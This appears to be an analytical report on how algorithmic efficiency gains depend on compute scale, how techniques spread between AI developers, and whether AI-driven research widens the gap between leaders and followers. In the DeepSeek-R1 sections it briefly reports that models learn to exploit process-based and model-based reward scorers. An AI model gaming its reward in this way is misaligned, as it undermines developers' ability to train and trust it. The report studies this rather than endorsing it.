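Nearly every language-model developer now uses transformers and can look up the Chinchilla rule, so both of the big scale-dependent gains have already reached developers with little compute. The switch to transformers did leave these developers further behind. On the fitted curves, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has 17% more removable loss than the leader if both use LSTMs, and 24% more if both use transformers. If both keep training transformers and the compute gap stays tenfold, the figure will stay at 24%, and only new scale-dependent techniques would increase it.

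The argument also applies less to fixed capabilities than it seems to. A technique saves a fixed amount of compute at any given level of performance, even if it saves more at higher levels. Once developers have adopted transformers, training larger ones does not reduce the compute needed to match last year's performance. If the two old changes accounted for nearly all progress, that compute requirement would have almost stopped falling after 2022.

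The training compute needed to reach a given capability has kept falling for reasons other than the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. Alibaba's two Qwen models are both transformers, and the elevenfold drop between them came well after Chinchilla. Epoch AI also observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

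Whether efficiency gains depend on scale matters for proposals to limit training runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses a proposed international agreement to cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, which is an argument for restricting research as well. If much of the measured progress came from growing runs, a cap alone would work better than that assumption implies. Using the first version of the MIT paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute budgets grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with runs held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the transformer. But the argument applies to future progress only if newer techniques also depend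 on scale.

### Mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts are the best-documented newer candidate for a gain that grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated their saving as a constant 2x, but noted that better ways of scaling them might change this. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group and found that the saving grows as compute increases and as the share of experts that work on each token shrinks. They used runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP to predict a saving of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. They then trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens, and it slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text.

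The growth is slow, though. Their equation contains a logarithm of compute, and taking it as base 10 reproduces the predicted 7x. The saving for such a model would then rise by only about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would get about four-fifths of the leader's saving, compared with about two-fifths in the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

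Other estimates disagree. Forethought cites an earlier study that put the compute saving at 20x at only 10^20 FLOP, also growing with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests a constant saving. It derives the same scaling exponents as for dense models, counted by active parameters, and describes when adding experts mainly changes the constants. For a small developer, memory may be a bigger obstacle than a smaller compute saving, because the chips have to hold every expert, including idle ones.

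### Optimisers

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP consider a whole matrix of parameters at once, and one early study found that Muon trained models twice as efficiently as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports a much smaller advantage that shrinks as models grow, to 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. If that trend holds, these optimisers would be more useful to small developers than to large ones.

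The savings may shrink because of poorly chosen settings. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out how the learning rate and related settings should change as a model grows. With their rules, Muon, SOAP and a third optimiser, Shampoo, all saved about 1.4x at sizes from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the saving disappeared as the models grew. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can look like a 40% difference in compute, so slightly bad tuning can create or hide a trend. Poor tuning could also have affected the comparison between LSTMs and transformers.

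Work from 2026 mostly supports a steady saving, with some growth in longer runs. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), Muon needed 1.4 to 1.7 times fewer tokens than AdamW, and this changed little as training went further past the length the Chinchilla rule recommends. A newer optimiser, ADANA, did worse than Muon in shorter runs but matched it in the longest ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a variant of Muon that saves 20% to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters, and more in longer training. Developers with little compute can still train a small model for a long time, so a saving that grows with training length excludes few of them. Qiu and colleagues have also published their code, so others can skip much of the search for good settings.

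### Reinforcement learning

No one has published a curve showing how the saving from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Forethought thinks the saving probably grows with compute, but calls the question deeply uncertain. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training has any successes to reinforce, and small models seem to level off at much lower scores than large ones.

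*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives one way to compare methods. It describes a model's score R after reinforcement learning with compute C by an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the method approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and B sets the curve's steepness. If one method has a higher ceiling than another, the compute it saves grows sharply as the target score nears the lower ceiling. Beyond that ceiling, no amount of compute is enough for the weaker method. A developer that can afford only a short run might see little difference between the two methods, but could still tell which to choose, because curves fitted to the early part of training closely predicted the final results.

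Model size also matters. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which covers models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models generally improved more for the same compute. The advantage levelled off towards the top of the range, and with small budgets the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one. A developer with little compute can download an open-weight model of that size instead of pre-training one, and pay only for the reinforcement learning, as long as other companies keep releasing good models.

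### Whether large runs will keep their advantage

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example of how algorithms could favour large developers:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Suppose the leader has T = 100, a follower has T = 10, and A rises from 10 to 100. The leader's capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000, while the follower's stays at 100 even if the follower knows all of the leader's methods.

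*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements that developers shared produced a 7.5-fold gain. It finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. This suggests that efficiency gains are not limited to the largest training runs, although large companies also make many of the smaller models.

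Cunningham and colleagues also question whether the past dependence of efficiency gains on scale is inherent to algorithms. Developers were expanding their compute, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well in large runs, and they could test them there. If compute stayed scarce, researchers might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Some techniques that suit developers with little compute may remain undiscovered because leading developers have had little reason to look for them.

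## Whether finding new techniques takes frontier-scale experiments

If only frontier-scale experiments could show which techniques work, the leading developers would make all the discoveries, and everyone else would have to wait for them to be published or leaked. Most published experiments are far smaller than frontier scale. But the leading developers use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, which suggests that a few small tests are not enough.

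### From a small trial to a full training run

The first test of a new technique usually takes little compute. A researcher trains one small model with the technique and another without it, on the same data, and compares their losses. If the technique helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, fits a curve to each series of results and extends both curves to the size of the planned run. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 plots smaller runs with a smooth curve through them that predicted the final model's performance. The developer may then do a few large test runs, often called *derisking runs*, before using the technique in the full run.

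When a technique is tested at increasing scales, the largest run uses most of the compute. Runs at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP take about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in total, and a run at 10^23 FLOP would take nine times as much as all four together. A developer can therefore try many ideas in small models but only a few in large ones, and has to guess which ideas to test at larger scales.

Small trials mislead when the saving changes with scale. Suppose a technique has a CEG of 1.3 at 10^19 FLOP, and the CEG falls by 5% with each tenfold increase in compute. It would still be 1.17 at 10^21 FLOP but only 0.96 at 10^25, so the technique would waste compute in a full run. To predict this, the researcher would have to detect the fall from 1.3 to 1.17, a difference of only about 0.6% in loss. Slightly mistuned settings can produce an error of that size, as they did in the comparisons of optimisers.

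Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the same problem in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is choosing among them with imperfect information, because changes that help small models can hurt large ones. As a reason to keep doing big runs, he said that a team that only improves efficiency in small models may drift away from methods that scale.

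A developer with less compute has an easier version of this problem, because its techniques only have to work at the size of its own final run. If that run takes 10^24 FLOP, a test at 10^22 is the same fraction of the final run as a test at 10^24 would be for a leader training with 10^26. The smaller developer won't learn whether the technique would also work for the leader, but it doesn't need to know that to reach a fixed capability.

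### The compute behind 36 published innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the innovations from DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which were among the best open-weight models when they came out and whose developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and, where the paper gave enough information, recorded the combined speed of the chips.

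Here are some of the estimates, with what the same amount of compute would cost to rent at the H100 prices and speeds that Denain and Wu assume:

| Innovation | Origin | Compute (FLOP) | Rental cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW optimiser (2017) | German university | 1.8 × 10^19 | $20–100 |
| Transformer (2017) | Google | 4.0 × 10^19 | $50–220 |
| Rotary position embedding (2021) | Chinese company | 9.6 × 10^19 | $120–540 |
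| FlashAttention (2022) | US university | 6.2 × 10^20 | $750–3,500 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10^23 | $130,000–590,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10^23 | $190,000–880,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Meta | 3.9 × 10^23 | $460,000–2.2 million |

The technique in the last row took the most compute of all 36. Nine of the 36, or a quarter, took negligible compute. Most of those nine are ways to split a training run across many chips or to get the same result in less time. These don't change the result mathematically, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that it still performs well. Some still need many chips for a short test, and the most demanding one used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s.

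Among the other 27 innovations, the compute used grew 2.53x a year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x), while the speed of the hardware grew 2.14x a year. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were paying for larger experiments. The training budgets of notable models have grown faster, at about 4.1x a year. If both rates hold, experiments will become more expensive but smaller relative to the training runs they are meant to improve.

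Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a legal cap on compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The same reasoning applies to export controls, since rival countries probably already have enough chips for this kind of research.

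The half of Barnett's innovations that fit within the GPT-2 compute cap are mostly the older ones. All eight of the innovations from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, and seven took over 30 times as much. The result for eight H100s has a different weakness, because 13 of the 36 entries, including all eight from 2024, have no hardware figure. Half of the 2024 innovations took more than about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s over a year at 35% of peak speed. So the results are good evidence that a small group could have made many of the earlier discoveries, but much weaker evidence that it could make the current ones.

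If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs non-negligible compute will take about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Those levels are still 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Renting 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.2 million to $5.6 million at the prices above. MiniMax could pay for several projects of that size out of the $141 million it spends on R&D compute in a year, but few university groups could pay for one.

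### What the published figures leave out

Barnett's 36 estimates add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well under half of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Renting that much compute would cost between $1.8 million and $8.4 million. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final training runs. The successful experiments that end up in papers are a tiny part of what a leading developer pays for.

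Barnett notes that the estimates don't count failed trials or preliminary work that never reached a paper. They cover the paper that introduced each innovation but usually not the later work showing that it holds up at scale, which may take much more compute. They also leave out post-training and unpublished work by closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures are therefore lower bounds on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because people with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

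Two techniques on the list suggest how much compute developers use to test a published technique for themselves. OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP in the experiments that introduced *fill-in-the-middle* training, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage. DeepSeek later used more, 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, to test the technique for its own models. For multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead, DeepSeek used nearly half as much compute on its own version as Meta had used on the original. A developer that reads about a technique can avoid repeating failed attempts, but it may still need a lot of compute for a serious test.

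### How developers divide their research compute

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's split from press reports about documents the company showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter's spending is a projection. Epoch estimated the final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

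Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI analysis covers 2024, while the other two each cover twelve months running into 2025.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Left for everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

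If followers could skip most experiments by copying the leaders, they should put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, because about 40% of its estimated training compute comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute MiniMax hasn't published. Without the Hailuo models the share would be about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes the cost of researching them. Denain and Wu acknowledge that estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, can't settle the question. Still, MiniMax and Z.ai both spend several times as much on other R&D as on final runs, so copying has not freed them from experiments.

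These shares don't prove that discovery needs frontier-scale experiments, though they are often taken as proof. "Everything else" includes generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer FLOP. More importantly, the shares don't measure the size of each experiment. A company could spend $100 million on one huge test or on hundreds of small ones. MiniMax's $109 million would pay for the published experiments on latent attention more than a hundred times over.

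A large experiment budget might therefore be most useful for trying many ideas. Most ideas fail, even in tiny experiments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, where each training run now takes only minutes. They spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, and each 1% improvement in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work. OpenAI's non-final spending was about 41 times MiniMax's and 24 times Z.ai's, so it could pay for many more failed experiments.

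Epoch AI also points out that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have always had plenty of compute. But compute may not be why these companies found them. Repeating the experiments in Google's transformer paper would cost a few hundred dollars at most. Google also employed the people who thought of the transformer, and rich companies are still better at hiring. Epoch estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

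### Techniques from developers with less compute

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer with limited compute that finds its own techniques. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, although Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

One of the five is *multi-head latent attention*. A transformer generating text keeps information about every earlier token in memory, which takes up a lot of space for long texts. Latent attention stores a compressed version of this information. DeepSeek published it in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The experiments on latent attention took between 0.3% and 1.6% as much compute. Those on DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, which splits the model into many smaller experts, took slightly less. Moonshot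 AI, another Chinese developer, later used latent attention in its large model Kimi K2.

These experiments were small by OpenAI's standards, but not by a university's. An academic with four H100s would need more than three and a half years to repeat the work on latent attention. The term "compute-poor" covers both DeepSeek and that academic, but the evidence about DeepSeek doesn't apply to people with a thousandth of its compute.

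DeepSeek also developed GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method it used to train R1. Many earlier methods train a second model to estimate how well each attempt should score. GRPO doesn't need the second model, because it has the model try the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. GRPO belongs to post-training, which Barnett's list excludes. Barnett suggests that experiments on post-training may take much less compute, because post-training generally uses much less than pre-training. He notes that this could change as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

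The optimiser Muon started at a much smaller scale. It first became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, where the first record run took 45 minutes on eight H100s. That is at most 2 × 10^19 FLOP, even if the chips ran at peak speed throughout. Moonshot has since used Muon to train Kimi K2, and Z.ai has used it for GLM-4.5. Kimi K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much as that first record run. To make Muon work well in larger models, Moonshot found that it had to rescale the optimiser's updates and add *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. So contributors to a public contest discovered Muon, and a company with far less compute than OpenAI made it work at scale.

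Rotary position embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text for a transformer, also took little compute to develop. A Chinese company developed it with about 10^20 FLOP, and both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it. Seven of the 36 innovations, including AdamW and FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate attention), came from universities.

These examples are subject to survivorship bias. AdamW and the transformer appear to have needed little compute because they turned out to work at every scale, which other developers showed through years of larger and larger runs. A researcher who had both results in 2017 could not have known that they would. The list also includes only techniques that open-weight developers could learn about, so it leaves out anything that OpenAI or Google found with a large experiment and kept secret. Still, the transformer kept working from 4 × 10^19 FLOP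 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24, so a test can be useful without being close to the size of the final run. Frontier-scale experiments help developers choose among techniques, and some techniques may be impossible to find without them, but many important ones did not require them.

### When AI systems do the research

Developers with little compute have made discoveries partly because good ideas came from people, and DeepSeek has very good people. If AI systems do more of the research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers. It can also use its newest models before anyone else can buy access to them. In April 2026, Epoch AI called this a wildcard that could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same, but thought the effect was not yet large. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three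 times its 2025 budget.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that the effect is now large. A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The team estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

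METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when other developers' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It is also uncertain how well the result applies to messier work without clear answers.

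In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, convert METR's figures into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their models had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They all now expect that during 2027 a company will likely have AI researchers good enough to replace its human ones, unless developers deliberately slow down.

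Suppose efficiency improves 3x a year, and this progress speeds up by a factor of 1.7 at the leading developer but not at its followers. The leader's yearly gain would be 3^1.7, or about 6.5x, and a tenfold gap in effective compute would grow to about 22-fold within a year. This is roughly an upper bound, because it assumes that followers copy nothing and don't use AI themselves. METR also measured overall progress in capabilities, which may not translate directly into efficiency gains.

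Google's experience in October suggested the opposite. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is Google's safety and security report on one of its newest models. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the pace of progress had not increased significantly. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Google DeepMind has nearly as much compute as OpenAI, so if its finding is right, a huge supply of chips doesn't automatically produce faster research.

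The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since sounded more optimistic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the two statements don't strictly conflict, since AI could be doing a large share of the work without raising the overall pace.

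Followers can also use AI models to do research. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes how MiniMax's model M2.7 reads training logs and diagnoses changes in the results once researchers have defined the experiment. MiniMax could also pay for a leading developer's released models. But The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that besides getting access to a model, a smaller developer would have to work out good procedures, pay for repeated runs and supply enough human oversight. In spring 2026, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT record, and they contributed little, but the models now available are considerably stronger.

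Automation could make discovery depend more or less on compute. If AI systems make ideas plentiful, the limit will be the compute to test them, and the company with the most chips will run the most tests. But AI systems with better judgement could predict from small trials which techniques will hold up at scale, which would help developers that can't afford large trials. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show which is more likely, because Anthropic's AI researchers and their experiments need chips of their own.

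The published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it redacted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic apparently believes that competitors could do some of the same things if they knew how. If its advantage came only from owning more chips, it would have little reason to keep this information secret.

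## How techniques spread from one developer to another

A developer can learn a technique from another by reading a paper, downloading a model, hiring a rival's staff, hearing a rumour or stealing files. Sometimes it can work out the technique itself once it knows that a rival has succeeded. Most of these routes convey the main idea but leave out exact settings, failed attempts and engineering skill.

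### Papers, weights and code

Developers can read a paper the day it comes out but may still struggle to make its method work. Much depends on *hyperparameters*, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning model, compares the company's own reinforcement learning method, GRPO, with a widely used one, PPO. PPO did considerably worse on mathematics problems when a setting called λ was 0.95, the default in most free implementations, but nearly caught up when λ was 1.0. A developer who kept the default could have wrongly concluded that PPO was a poor method.

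Papers also rarely describe what failed. The R1 paper is an exception and describes two approaches that DeepSeek gave up. One was to score each step of the model's reasoning, but steps were hard to define and check, and models learn to exploit the scorer. The other was the kind of search that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used to explore possible moves. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and the search got stuck. DeepSeek warns that its failures don't prove these approaches can't work, but other developers who try them will at least know which problems to expect.

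Developers who download an open-weight model get its capabilities and the details of its architecture, but they don't learn how to train another one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes R1's reasoning data as coming "from unknown sources", even though all of R1's parameters were available to download. DeepSeek's revised paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, supplies much of the missing information. It lists the datasets, including 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 coding contest problems, and gives the main hyperparameters. The online manuscript announces the data's public release, but has "xxx" where the address should be. The code that DeepSeek describes releasing is for running the model, not training it.

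Engineering skill is hard to convey in a paper. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, quoted in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, points out that many of DeepSeek's methods were not new, including custom communication between chips and more compact ways of storing numbers. Chang thinks the remarkable part was combining them into a leading model.

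### Staff, talk and theft

People who change jobs can take much of this unwritten knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). All three companies had about a million H100-equivalents or more at the end of 2025, so at least 60% of the leavers went to another developer with plenty of compute.

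Some of the others start companies. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. That is nearly eight times what MiniMax spends on R&D compute in a year, so a new company with famous founders may not be short of compute for long.

Zeki's figures also suggest that knowledge leaves some companies more slowly than others. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if its staff leave at a normal rate, so the figures don't prove that Anthropic is unusually good at keeping people.

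Informal talk can spread techniques faster than hiring, but it usually conveys only a hint about what worked. Anson Ho of Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. Ho also thinks the benefits of being near other AI companies go mostly to the compute-rich ones clustered in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Theft could give a developer things that the legal routes don't, including a closed model's parameters and the internal code and records behind it. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. Such files could save a rival a lot of engineering work, though the rival would still need the chips. It's hard to judge how much theft contributes, because successful thieves don't disclose it and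 victims may not notice it.

### Working it out from the result

Ho compares some breakthroughs to the four-minute mile. Once one developer succeeds, others know the goal is reachable and put more effort into it. One of Epoch AI's examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew AlphaFold 2's broad design but not its specific architecture, loss functions or new training methods. DeepMind published those details on the same day RoseTTAFold came out.

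RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. Epoch estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient of the two, so the academics who built RoseTTAFold had probably missed something.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) revealed the central idea of using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length before answering. Graphs showed accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics exam, rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI also described habits the model had learned, such as correcting its mistakes and trying a different approach, and showed a few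 examples of its reasoning.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not explain the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, giving "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Three of its researchers discussed o1 in a public talk on 4 October, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). The safety report for the full o1, published on 5 December (OpenAI, 2024), again described the training in general terms.

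By late November 2024, DeepSeek had a preview model that supposedly matched o1-preview in mathematics. A commenter on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024) warned that such claims often disappoint, and that o1-preview was much weaker than the full o1, which was still in training. Alibaba also produced a reasoning model that year, QwQ-32B-Preview, which solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems.

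DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, and did better than o1 on five of the eleven measures for which *DeepSeek-R1* lists both models. It was much worse at recalling obscure facts, answering 30% of questions correctly against o1's 47%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

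DeepSeek knew that reinforcement learning worked, but it still had to make most of the practical decisions, including how to reward the model. For reasoning problems, it chose simple rules that gave points for a correct final answer, or for code that passed the tests, and for using the required format. It did not use a second model to judge the reasoning because it had found such models easy to exploit.

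For the algorithm, it used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each problem. The method turns each attempt's reward r into an *advantage* A:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If four attempts are correct and earn one point each, and the other 12 earn nothing, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

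DeepSeek also had to find out how large a model needed to be for reinforcement learning to work. It first tried a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 16 billion, but neither improved meaningfully, and both started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked with models of 32 billion parameters and above. In the full-size run, which started from DeepSeek-V3's base model, reinforcement learning alone raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Without DeepSeek's account, another developer might have tried the method on a small model and given up.

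OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI models. To show that its reinforcement learning method doesn't depend on such examples, DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released before OpenAI's o1. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. This supports the claim about the method, but doesn't show what R1 was trained on. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, also thinks other developers' replications show that the recipe is probably sufficient on its own.

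Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of its speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Most of the difference comes from the base models. R1's base model, V3, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or most of R1's total. For o1, Epoch assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. We can therefore infer almost nothing from these estimates about how much compute each company used for reinforcement learning.

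DeepSeek puts the cost of turning its V3 base model into R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Training the base model cost about another $6 million, and neither figure includes failed experiments. But a developer that downloads a base model and follows the published method could afford that last step. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

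The technique took longer to spread than the four months between the o1 announcement and R1, because, as Ho notes, OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it.

### How much efficiency stays with its developer

If techniques spread instantly and completely, every developer would get the same performance from the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens and two colleagues at MIT, measures how far this is from being true. They gathered 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

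ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute. The left side converts the score into log-odds, because a score can't exceed 100%. The term δ depends on when the model came out and represents progress that all developers share. The term ν depends on the developer and represents its "secret sauce". The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to the individual model.

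The fit gives β = 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. The shared improvement between the first and last periods raised the log-odds by 0.69, equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

Developers in the sample differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Nvidia and Microsoft were about 61 times as efficient as the small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Models from the same developer also differed greatly. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Across the whole sample, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explains 14%. Nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models.

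At the frontier, compute explains 80% to 90% of performance. The top score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Under the fitted equation, the growth in training compute alone more than accounts for the improvement.

Efficiency mattered more at lower levels of capability. Among ten major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developers' proprietary techniques contributed about equally to this fall. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the fall was almost 8,000-fold.

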